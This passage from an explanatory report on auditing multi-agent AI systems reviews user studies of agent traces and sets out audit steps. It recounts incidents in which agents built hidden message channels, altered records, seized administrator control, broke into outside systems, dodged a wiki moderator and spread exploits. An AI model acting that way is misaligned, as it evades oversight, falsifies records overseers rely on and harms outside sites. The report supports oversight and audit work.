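The history of the visits supports the critics, since the investigators got the better data only because OpenAI chose to invite them back. But they also published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI and described the weaknesses of their own work in detail. Krueger worries about what investigators in this position might leave out, which nobody can check from the published text. METR doesn't present this as a full inquiry. According to The Decoder, it thinks an investigation that also traced the causes in training could take weeks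 or months.

### How far the records could be trusted

The investigators' two main sources were the transcripts and a copy of the message board. To check one against the other, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this, they estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But most of the transcripts were missing small parts, so they think the transcripts cover only a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

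Such a check is possible whenever an event is recorded in two places. The software firm could run one on the supplier assistant by picking queries from its search server's log and looking for each in the search worker's trace. If any were missing, the trace would be incomplete.

The copy of the board was incomplete too. OpenAI estimates that the copy held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package store, but the agents had also exchanged some files on outside services. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events.

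Agents had also altered some of the records, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated were false in places. The alterations they found were small and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good forgery would be hard to find, so the true share could be higher.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors receive a different record from the one the investigators received. An auditor usually gets a copy and needs to know which record it came from and whether the agents could write to that record.

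### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

It covers a longer period and describes agents leaving notes for one another in the package store from 12 May, when one of them needed a file it couldn't reach. It also describes a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after the investigators' period ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. An unsanctioned channel can thus connect runs that never overlap, and a tester who looks at one run at a time would miss the connection.

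OpenAI also offers an explanation based on training, which the outsiders had no mandate to investigate. Its models learn to work together through an official collaboration tool, and OpenAI believes that some of them generalised this behaviour to improvised channels when the tool was switched off. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on data that only OpenAI has examined.

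The claims most relevant to someone like the consultant are about OpenAI's products. The agents in the test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task to less than 1% of the earlier level. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in Codex before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

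It is reasonable to conclude that four agents writing a supplier report are very unlikely to attack another company. But the experiments measured break-ins, so they don't show how often agents in a product pass information through unexpected places. That is a much smaller step than a break-in and would be harder to notice.

### A message board on the open web

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Nine days after OpenAI published this assessment, four outside researchers reported that other OpenAI agents had built a message board under quite different conditions.

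The site was DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The number of agents is unknown because one agent can use several names.

These agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*, they had to research questions in several rounds, with much less time from the second round on. Some got questions that others had already answered, so the agents posted answers and predictions of what would come next. If OpenAI scored only the answers, an agent that had copied a correct one would have looked like a fast and accurate researcher.

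Willison (2026) summarises the researchers' timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents first posted links to DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and removed the pages as spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or one every 46 seconds. When they saw that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a burst on 1 and 2 July.

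The moderator was therefore the first outsider to see the messages, three months before the public heard of them. He had the full text but no reason to think it was a conversation among agents from an AI company.

After the Hugging Face attack, the four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, tried to find out whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and used a script to look further into each kind. They found the wiki in late August. They later published the data, so anyone can repeat their analysis, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the Hugging Face transcripts.

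*OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, an Outlook Business article based on Reuters' account, reports three kinds of evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI. About half the names seemed to refer to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also appeared to have visited the site after the activity.

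None of this evidence would be enough on its own to show that the agents were OpenAI's. Anyone can type a company's name into an open wiki, and these agents even opened an account with almost the same name as one of the administrators. Many companies rent Microsoft's servers. The visits are the hardest of the three to explain if the agents belonged to somebody else, because they show that someone at OpenAI was interested in the pages. OpenAI confirmed after publication that the agents were its own, but did not comment on the details.

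### What the wiki could not show

Outsiders could read these agents' messages to one another, while the consultant cannot read her assistant's internal messages. An unsanctioned channel on a public site may be easier to read than an official one that the provider encrypts. But the researchers had only the messages, not the agents' instructions, reasoning or final answers. Dima (2026), in *Agenți AI asociați cu OpenAI au găsit o cale de a comunica*, notes that they couldn't establish the agents' goals or whether the agents were in training or in a test.

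Willison also asks how so many agents came to choose the same obscure wiki. He suggests that training may have rewarded agents that used it, so later agents had already learned to use it. The messages alone can't confirm this.

It is also unclear when OpenAI found out. The edits stopped abruptly after the visits from OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had seen the pages and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew in June, but the agents' run might also have ended on schedule. Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for weeks before the story appeared in September. OpenAI has not given a date, according to Nolan, and it denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

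Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported on 9 September that independent researchers had identified more sites with similar activity. One of them had found more within hours of the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). According to the blog post *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* by the consultant Januschewsky (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation discovered on its own, and reported in October, that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests.

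The speed of these discoveries suggests that people had missed the earlier activity mainly because nobody was looking. But such a search can find only agents that wrote something on a public page. It would have missed the message board in OpenAI's package store, and Hugging Face learned of its intruder only from damage to its own systems. An audit that tests for unintended channels therefore has to cover places both inside and outside the system.

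Otherwise, the public depends on disclosure. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. OpenAI said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour and that it would publish its own framework, which would be voluntary.

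### A swarm with official channels

If agents will look for ways to communicate anyway, an operator might do better to give them a channel that people can watch. In a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, 100 agents had official channels while they worked on 71 mathematical problems. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the agents started cheating and counter-cheating. An exploit spread through the swarm and other agents reported it, but nobody acted on the reports.

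The researchers could see both the exploit and the complaints because the channels were their own, but a user who received only a list of solved problems might have seen neither. In this respect, the study supports the case for monitored channels, because agents that work in isolation or in secret cannot warn the operator about one another on a channel the operator reads.

But a warning helps only if some person or program is responsible for reading it and can stop the run. OpenAI's responders had found the message board by 27 June and let the test continue. In the supplier case, the orchestrator might ignore a warning that the search worker was sending out the client's name, and the software firm might never open the log containing it. The firm could make such a warning halt the run, but then one mistaken agent could stop everyone's work.

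OpenAI's report also gives a reason for doubt. If its models learned to improvise channels because they had been rewarded for using an official one, then giving agents a monitored channel could make them more likely to build another when the monitored one is missing or doesn't suit them.

DeepMind's study describes only one run, so it can't show how often an exploit spreads. Its 100 agents are not independent trials, because they could read one another's messages and one agent's discovery could change what all the others did. An exploit spread in that run, a result compatible with exploits spreading in anywhere from about 5% to 100% of runs.

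A proper test would repeat the same problems with and without an official channel, and search both kinds of run for messages in places where there should be none. If an official channel reduced the share of runs with a hidden channel from 50% to 20%, the researchers would need about 40 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 8,000 agents in swarms of this size, which is fewer than OpenAI started for the test that ended at Hugging Face.

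## User studies: what people notice when the agents' work is shown

The moderator of the German wiki could read everything the agents posted there, but he thought it was spam. The consultant might also misunderstand her assistant's internal messages if she could see them. Several experiments give some idea of what she would gain from seeing them, although most used a single agent.

### Reading a conversation among five agents

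Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, watched people read the messages between the agents in Microsoft's Magentic-One. The researchers chose two web research questions that the agents consistently got wrong, one of them about a baseball player's statistics in 1977. One log had 71 messages (6,368 words) and the other had 90 (7,230 words).

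Six people with computer science backgrounds each diagnosed errors in both runs, with 15 minutes for each run. For one run they used AGDebugger, which lets the user edit a message and restart the agents from that point. For the other they could only read the log. With the tool, they spent about 10 minutes reading before they tried any edits. Reading even the shorter log takes about 25 minutes at 250 words a minute, so they must have skimmed or skipped some of it. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good without it.

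Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer one of the failed runs to the right answer, starting from a list of the errors the first six had found. Two succeeded, both by editing an early message. More than half of the group's 24 edits added more specific instructions. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked or the rerun had just gone differently.

Everyone in the study knew that the run had failed, and the first six participants also had the correct answer. The consultant, who has no experience building agents, would have to become suspicious of a report that looks fine. The study is good evidence that specialists take a long time to diagnose failures, but it can't show whether anyone would notice a hidden failure unprompted.

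### Approving a plan and its steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

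The main measure was calibrated trust, the share of cases in which a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. It was 50% or 51% in all four groups, so taking part didn't improve people's judgment of the plan.

The currency task needed two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the assistant made only one of them. The task failed for everyone who couldn't edit the plan. Yet 80% to 89% of these participants trusted the plan, and just over half still trusted the result.

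On another task, the measure is too harsh. He and colleagues classed the credit card plan as flawed, but the assistant working alone still completed the task correctly 78% of the time. A participant who expected a correct outcome was usually right, but was scored as having misplaced trust.

User involvement helped when users could recognise a mistake. For a trip to Japan, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting users correct its actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. But the alarm plan was already right, and letting users edit it lowered the share from 95% to 75%. Users who took part also reported a higher mental load. All four groups saw and rated the plan, so the experiment tests the effect of controlling the work, not of seeing it.

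### The answer alone, a summary or the full trace

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made a more direct comparison of what people see. They asked 125 high school graduates to judge eight answers each to hard exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. They chose problems that the participants probably couldn't solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

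The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, one also saw a summary of the model's reasoning, and one saw the full reasoning. Another saw an argument for the answer, and the last saw arguments for and against it. In the table, the middle column of figures can be calculated from the other two.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments overall |
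|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but their figures support this only weakly. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer (47%, compared with 42% among those who saw the full reasoning).

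Seeing the full reasoning seems to have helped people recognise right answers but not catch wrong ones. People shown arguments for and against rejected wrong answers most often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so their 6-point lead over people shown the answer alone could easily be chance.

### Feeling informed, relying on the system and catching errors

Trust, reliance and catching errors are separate effects, though designers often treat them as one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. Catching errors differs from both, because someone who rejects every answer relies on none of them and still can't tell good answers from bad.

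In a test with 26 people, *PaperTrail* (2026) displayed the evidence for each claim a model made about research papers. Participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it didn't change significantly.

Showing an AI's reasoning can also make people rely on it when they shouldn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew an important fact that the AI lacked, and the researchers had told them that the AI lacked it. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw a brief version of its reasoning (81.3%) than when they saw none (77.3%). A longer version made almost no further difference.

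*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured participants' confidence, speed and accuracy. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged the results of web research tasks completed by Magentic-UI, an assistant that can browse the web and run code. Half of the results were wrong. Participants saw the ordinary trace for some tasks and, for the others, a version with a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from both to the relevant steps.

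Participants made 35 correct judgments out of 48 (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 (77%) with the new version. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right results.

But when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new version, up from 3.6. An operator who measured only confidence might therefore have called the redesign a success. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds with the new version instead of 271, though with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

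### The case for showing less

The simplest objection is length, since reading a log for half an hour could take the consultant longer than redoing the sum. Even a complete log may not give her the information she needs. *DiLLS* (2026) reports developers' complaints that related actions are scattered across the log and some important information isn't stated anywhere.

Agents also write messages for other agents. Developers interviewed by Epperson and colleagues said a single message could be hard to interpret, for example when it contained the output of a program. Some participants later told the web-browsing agent to visit three sites before replying. The instruction was reasonable, but the agent could do only one thing at a time, which they couldn't have guessed from its messages. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), people who build multi-agent systems said developers need the internal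 detail and users need something simpler, though these are opinions rather than measured effects.

The more serious objection is that showing the agents' work can falsely reassure users. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often defended a wrong result by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. The consultant might see that the agents searched, calculated and checked, and never notice that the sum left out the freight. The trace can also be false. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

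People can find several agents more reassuring than one. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from panels of three or five AIs and relied on it more when the panel agreed. But once agents have talked to one another, their answers are no longer independent. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) found that debate consistently made three agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. If the consultant watched her agents reach a consensus, she could easily mistake it for three separate checks.

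### The case for showing more

People don't become careful just because an agent's work is hidden. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily caught defects that made a test fail, but when the code passed the tests, they often missed the defect and were confident that nothing was wrong. Many checked the work, but with generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem.

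The trace can offer a more specific check. If the consultant doubts the calculation, she can look at the sum and point to the missing freight, even though a second mistake makes the total right, so the software firm has a definite error to respond to. She could also search the outgoing queries for her client's name, which takes seconds and no knowledge of how agents work. One early adopter interviewed for *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) said that visibility could help people detect leaks of confidential documents.

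Checking the messages afterwards, though, is too late to prevent a leak. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and monitored it as it worked. If the consultant saw the query before it left the system, she could stop the run.

To catch a bad action in a live view, a user has to be watching when it happens. Many participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and do something else. A user who sees a bad action may still be unable to correct it. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an earlier comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents found that the choice affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. A live view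 is therefore most useful if it comes with a simple way to stop the run.

### Which displays have evidence behind them

There is some direct evidence that displaying the trace visually helps users. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual display called VibeTrace with a coding agent's ordinary log. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent did, where it went wrong and why, and they were faster and more accurate with VibeTrace. However, they could tell from the questions that there was an error, so their answers don't show whether they would have noticed it unprompted.

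Showing people opposing arguments can also help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AIs had argued opposite sides than after one AI had argued for an answer chosen at random. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. For the supplier report, one agent could defend the total while another looked for missing costs. Neither agent would mention the leaked name unless it could see the trace and had a reason to check it.

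The evidence for checklists is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first tried three kinds of summary, always with the full trace available. Participants caught 65% of wrong results with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. But participants used each format on different tasks, which may explain the checklist's advantage. In the later, better-controlled study, the checklist didn't lead people to catch more errors.

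The list of assumptions may still be worth having. When participants in the first study asked for the cost of annual aquarium passes, the agent often couldn't find the child's price and made one up. This happened in six runs, and only three participants noticed. The line "child's price estimated" would have been hard to miss. However, the researchers wrote their lists by hand, and they ticked requirements that the trace wrongly recorded as met. An automatic checklist that relied on the trace in the same way could mark a check as done when it had never run.

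Earlier experiments summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* suggest that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the source barely supports the claim. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends showing a finished batch of changes side by side with the original. This seems sensible for edited files, but the paper doesn't test it.

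### From one agent to several

Of these experiments, only the one by Epperson and colleagues clearly had people work through messages between agents, and its 14 participants all came from one company. Most of the others concern one model's reasoning or one agent's actions. *More Isn't Always Better* used advisers that gave separate opinions instead of dividing up a task.

Length is almost certainly a problem for multi-agent traces too, since more agents usually produce more text, and false reassurance probably is as well. But studies of single-agent traces can't show whether people would notice that a worker had ignored an instruction, or that the orchestrator had finished without waiting for the checker. A multi-agent trace might be easier to audit in one respect, because the reader can compare what a worker sent with what the orchestrator reported.

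Most of these studies also score people on whether they recognise a wrong result. In the supplier case, the total is right only because the missing freight and the old exchange rate cancel out. The skipped check and the leaked name don't change the total, so a participant who accepted the report would get full marks. A better experiment would give people a correct report with a trace in which the checker never ran or the client's name went to an outside site, and ask whether they would send the report to the client.

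## How to scope an audit, step by step

The consultant's firm is considering using the supplier assistant for all its clients and hires an auditor to find out whether it is reliable. "Reliable" could mean that the total in the report is correct, that the closing line about checked figures is true, or that the assistant keeps the client's secrets, and each requires different evidence. So the auditor has to decide what to test and what access to ask for before running any tests.

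*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-agent risk assessment as a young field without mature standards. There is no settled method for scoping an audit, but the experiments and incidents so far suggest a workable order of seven steps.

### 1. Write down the claim

The auditor should write a claim specific enough to test, stating what should not happen, how often it may happen anyway, and on what kind of task. "The assistant is safe" is too vague. A testable claim might be that at most 5% of the supplier reports that look correct went out before the checker had finished. The auditor should also decide what counts as a failure before reading any traces, because it is easy to change the definition after seeing an awkward case.

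No sample can prove that something never happens, so such a claim has to be restated as a limit on how often it happens. That limit largely determines how much work the audit takes. About 60 traces without a failure support a limit of 5%, but a limit of 1% takes about 300.

The client has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, although the auditor can estimate the actual rate. Reid and colleagues likewise separate analysing a risk, which includes measuring how likely a failure is, from deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The consultant's firm might tolerate a skipped check in one report out of 20 but not a leaked name in one out of 500.

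### 2. Fix the unit

The claim could be about a model, a single agent, the whole system, or the system along with the services and websites it uses. Testing the checker alone, with errors planted in the figures, would show whether it can find errors, but only a test of the whole system would show whether the orchestrator waits for the checker. A test for a leaked name also has to include outside services, because the query containing the name ends up on somebody else's server.

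A wider unit makes the results noisier. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, says that moving from a model to a system to several agents adds many sources of variation. The auditor can send the same quote several times to see how much of the variation comes from the system and how much from the quotes.

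The auditor should record the product version, the model behind each agent, the number of agents, and any setting that changes that number, such as reasoning effort in xAI's product. If the orchestrator creates workers during a run, the auditor should record the number of agents for each run. If the operator updates the product partway through the audit, the auditor will have two smaller samples, each from a different system.

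The scope of an audit also depends on who runs the agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report distinguishes systems where one organisation deploys every agent, systems where several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. The software firm deploys all four agents in the supplier assistant. But if the search worker began negotiating with the pump maker's sales agent, the software firm could hand over only the messages between the two agents. The auditor would have to ask the pump maker how its agent had decided what to write.

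### 3. List every channel and test the isolation

The auditor lists each place where one agent can write and another can read. For the supplier assistant, the list starts with the orchestrator's instructions, the workers' summaries, and the shared folder. It should also include file names, any memory kept between runs, cached web pages, and public sites that the search worker could edit.

If the operator says two agents can't communicate, the auditor should test this. One way is to write a random string to every place reachable from inside one agent's workspace, then search for that string from inside the other's. A simple program should do the writing and searching, because an agent might not try very hard. Four agents make only 12 ordered pairs, but 1,200 agents make about 1.4 million. With that many, it is more practical to list the services that more than one agent can reach and test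 each service. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found one another through such a service, their shared package store.

Agents may use some channels only when they face tasks they can't complete. Nearly all the tasks those agents discussed on their message board were ones no model had ever solved. An auditor could include a few impossible requests, such as asking for a price quote when the price page is missing, and then look for messages in unusual places. Finding none would be reassuring only about the places the auditor searched.

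### 4. Match each claim to the least access that can settle it

Asking for more access than the claim needs costs money and exposes confidential data. Asking for less produces an answer to a different question.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can settle about the supplier assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Submit quotes, read reports, watch test websites the auditor runs | How often the total is wrong on quotes like the test quotes | Whether the checker ran, and most failures that leave the report intact |
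| Operator logs | Read the times, tool calls and other events the software firm records | Whether the checker finished before the report went out, and whether queries through the firm's search service named the client | The text of encrypted messages, and anything the firm doesn't record |
| Full traces | Read every agent's instructions, messages, tool calls and memory | What the search worker received, and whether the calculation included freight | Whether a different message would have changed the report |
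| Permission to intervene | Change messages, plant errors and rerun the system | Whether the report depends on the checker's verdict | How the system behaves on tasks unlike those tested |

An audit can mix these levels. The auditor can test the claim about the checker using only times from the operator's log, without reading the agents' messages. For checking whether a name leaked, a complete log of outgoing queries is more useful than a trace with gaps.

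The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR proposes for incident investigations, and answering them can require different kinds of access within a single case. An investigator could look in the messages for signs that different instances of a model colluded. The investigator would need new runs to find out whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Tracing the behaviour to a particular training run requires training records, which none of the four levels includes.

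If the operator refuses the access needed to test a claim, the auditor should drop the claim or narrow it. Testing the claim about the checker through the interface alone would measure how often totals are wrong, but readers would probably take the result as evidence about the checker.

### 5. Sample runs whose answers look fine

Reports with errors are worth reading to find out what went wrong, but they can't show how often the system fails without causing a visible error in the report. To estimate that, the auditor needs a random sample of the reports that passed.

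The auditor should draw the sample, not the operator. The software firm can supply a list of run numbers, and the auditor can then pick runs from it at random and ask for their traces. Otherwise the firm might leave out the messy traces, perhaps just because they are harder to retrieve.

The auditor should not count traces that the firm can't produce as successes. Suppose the auditor asks for 60 traces, receives 54 and finds hidden failures in 9. The failure rate for the full sample would be 15% if all six missing traces were clean and 25% if all six contained failures. The auditor should publish both figures.

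### 6. Check the logs against independent records

A trace may be incomplete, and agents have altered records in at least one incident, so the auditor needs evidence that the agents can't alter and that the logging software didn't produce. A search company's invoice, the visitor log of a test website or the provider's usage totals would work.

Suppose the auditor picks 100 queries at random from the search company's records and finds 97 of them in the traces. The traces then lack about 3% of the queries, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 8%. The three missing queries are worth examining closely, because whatever kept them out of the traces may also have kept out similar ones.

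Monitoring software needs its own test, because a monitor that catches ordinary mistakes may still miss an agent that is trying to avoid detection. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

### 7. Write the scope statement

The scope statement gives the system and version, the dates, the access the auditor had, the number of runs and how the auditor chose them, and the failures the test could have caught. It should also list what the auditor did not observe and whose decision that was.

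The Hugging Face investigation is a good model. The report by Wijk and colleagues opens with the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, because Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The table shows readers which conclusions they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the reasoning.

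The statement should also include the auditor's own choices. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Without this disclosure, readers might have taken the lack of comparisons to mean that the companies were much alike.

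### A worked audit of the supplier assistant

Suppose the auditor writes quotes for invented clients and orders 200 reports from one version of the assistant. The auditor redoes each sum and compares each statement about a supplier with that supplier's accounts. If 20 reports contain an error, an output-only test would give a failure rate of 10%.

The auditor then draws 60 of the 180 passing reports at random and reads their traces. Nine contain a hidden failure, which is 15%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a share, gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%. If h is the rate of hidden failures among passing reports, then

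share of failures that an output-only test misses = 180h / (20 + 180h)

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden failures per passing report (h) | 8% | 15% | 26% |
| Hidden failures among the 180 | 15 | 27 | 47 |
| All failures among the 200 | 35 | 47 | 67 |
| Share that an output-only test misses | 42% | 57% | 70% |

The shares come from unrounded figures. The best estimate is that 47 of the 200 runs failed, more than twice as many as would be estimated from the reports alone. Even at the low end of the estimates, an output-only test misses about two in five failures.

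The range in the last row is slightly too wide for these 200 runs because the auditor has already read a third of the passing ones. Accounting for that narrows it to about 45% to 68%. For future runs, the range should be slightly wider than in the table, about 39% to 74%, because the number of visible errors will also vary.

The auditor may also have missed some failures. To estimate how many, a colleague could plant 20 known failures in other traces and mix those traces in with the real ones. If the auditor catches 16 of the 20, the nine failures found in the real traces probably represent about 11. The estimate of hidden failures then rises from 27 to 34, and the share of failures that an output-only test misses rises to 63%. This assumes that all nine were real failures, which a second reader should confirm.

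Now suppose the checker never finished in five of the nine runs, the client's name went to an outside site in three, and two mistakes cancelled out in one. The original claim was that at most 5% of correct-looking reports went out before the checker had finished. Five out of 60 is about 8%, but the interval runs from 4% to 18%, so the claim may still be true. If the real rate is 8%, the auditor would need to read roughly 400 traces to have a good chance of showing it is above 5%.

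A short program could check all 180 passing runs without anyone reading them, because the software firm's log records when each agent finished. It could check many more if the firm ordered another batch. A program could also search every outgoing query for the clients' names, though it would miss a query that described a client without naming it. It makes sense to read only for failures that a program can't recognise, such as a sum that leaves out the freight.

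The audit also lets the consultant estimate what share of failures surface in the answers, which the answers alone could not show. If the 20 visible errors all began inside the run, that share is about 43%. A later batch of 300 reports without a visible error would then put an upper limit of about 2% on the rate of all failures, whereas without the audit it would give no useful limit. The 2% limit holds only while the mix of failures stays the same. If the firm fixed its arithmetic but not its leaks, a smaller share of failures would surface, and the same 300 reports would support only a higher limit.

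### Two model scope statements

If the auditor had stopped after checking the reports, the scope statement might read:

> We tested version 3.2 of the supplier assistant through an ordinary user account from 2 to 6 November 2026. We ordered 200 reports on invented quotes of 2 to 40 pages, recalculated every total and compared every statement about a supplier with that supplier's published accounts. We found an error in 20 reports (10%, 95% interval 7% to 15%). We did not see the agents' instructions, messages, tool calls or shared files, so we do not know how many agents took part or whether any of them checked the figures. We cannot put an upper limit on the rate of failures that leave a report correct, such as disclosing a client's name to an outside site. Our results do not apply to longer quotes or other versions.

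After reading the traces, the auditor could write:

> We tested version 3.2 of the supplier assistant, which uses one orchestrator and three workers, from 2 to 6 November 2026. Of 200 reports on invented quotes, 180 had no visible error. We chose 60 of these at random, and the operator gave us all 60 traces. Nine traces contained a hidden failure (15%, 95% interval 8% to 26%). The checker did not finish in five, a client's name went to an outside site in three, and two mistakes cancelled out in one. In a separate test, our reader caught 16 of 20 planted failures, so the true rate is probably higher. We found 97 of 100 queries from the search company's records in the traces and could not explain the other three. We did not see the models' private reasoning, which the provider encrypts. We looked for messages in the shared folder and in file names, but not on public websites. We changed no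 messages, so we cannot say whether the reports depend on the checker's verdict. The operator removed its pricing rules from the traces, which did not affect our conclusions.

An operator will most want to shorten the second paragraph of each statement. If a general line such as "all tests have limitations" replaced it, the consultant's firm would not learn that the interface-only test left out leaked names entirely.

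### What changes for a swarm

Sixty traces from a four-agent system take a few days to read, but a swarm can produce more text in one run than a team could read in a year. An auditor testing a swarm therefore has to choose what to sample and use software for most of the reading.

Picking agents at random is usually a mistake. Agents in the same conversation copy one another's errors, so they are not independent trials. Suppose the auditor reads the traces of 300 agents, drawn from ten conversations of 30 agents each. If the correlation between agents in the same conversation is 0.5, the 300 traces provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. A single trace may also show only part of a failure. For example, one agent's trace could contain a request for help that is missing from the trace of the agent that never replied.

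It is better to sample whole conversations and read every message in them. Sampling individual messages and then reading the conversations around them would overrepresent long conversations. The auditor has to decide in advance where a conversation begins and ends, for example by starting from one message and following all the replies. If every agent reads the same message board, there is only one conversation, and the auditor needs several runs of the whole system.

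Some failures can't be found in any single conversation. If 1,000 agents each send 20 requests to a small website, no agent has done anything unusual, but the site may go down under 20,000 requests. The auditor should therefore also add up effects across all agents, such as requests per site, spending and accounts opened.

Automated reviewers make mistakes of their own, as the Hugging Face investigators found. If the auditor knows how often the reviewer errs, a standard correction gives a better estimate:

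true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a reviewer flags 600 of 5,000 conversations, or 12%. It catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of clean conversations. The true failure rate is then about 9%, and around 230 of the 600 flags are false alarms.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates that go into it. If the 5% false-alarm rate comes from 100 clean conversations that people read by hand, the real rate could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The true failure rate could then be as low as 1% or as high as 13%. Checking a few hundred more clean conversations by hand would narrow this range, while running the reviewer on another 5,000 conversations would hardly change it. The reviewer may also miss more of the failures that the agents tried to conceal, so the hand-checked set should include some of those.

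### What published guidance covers

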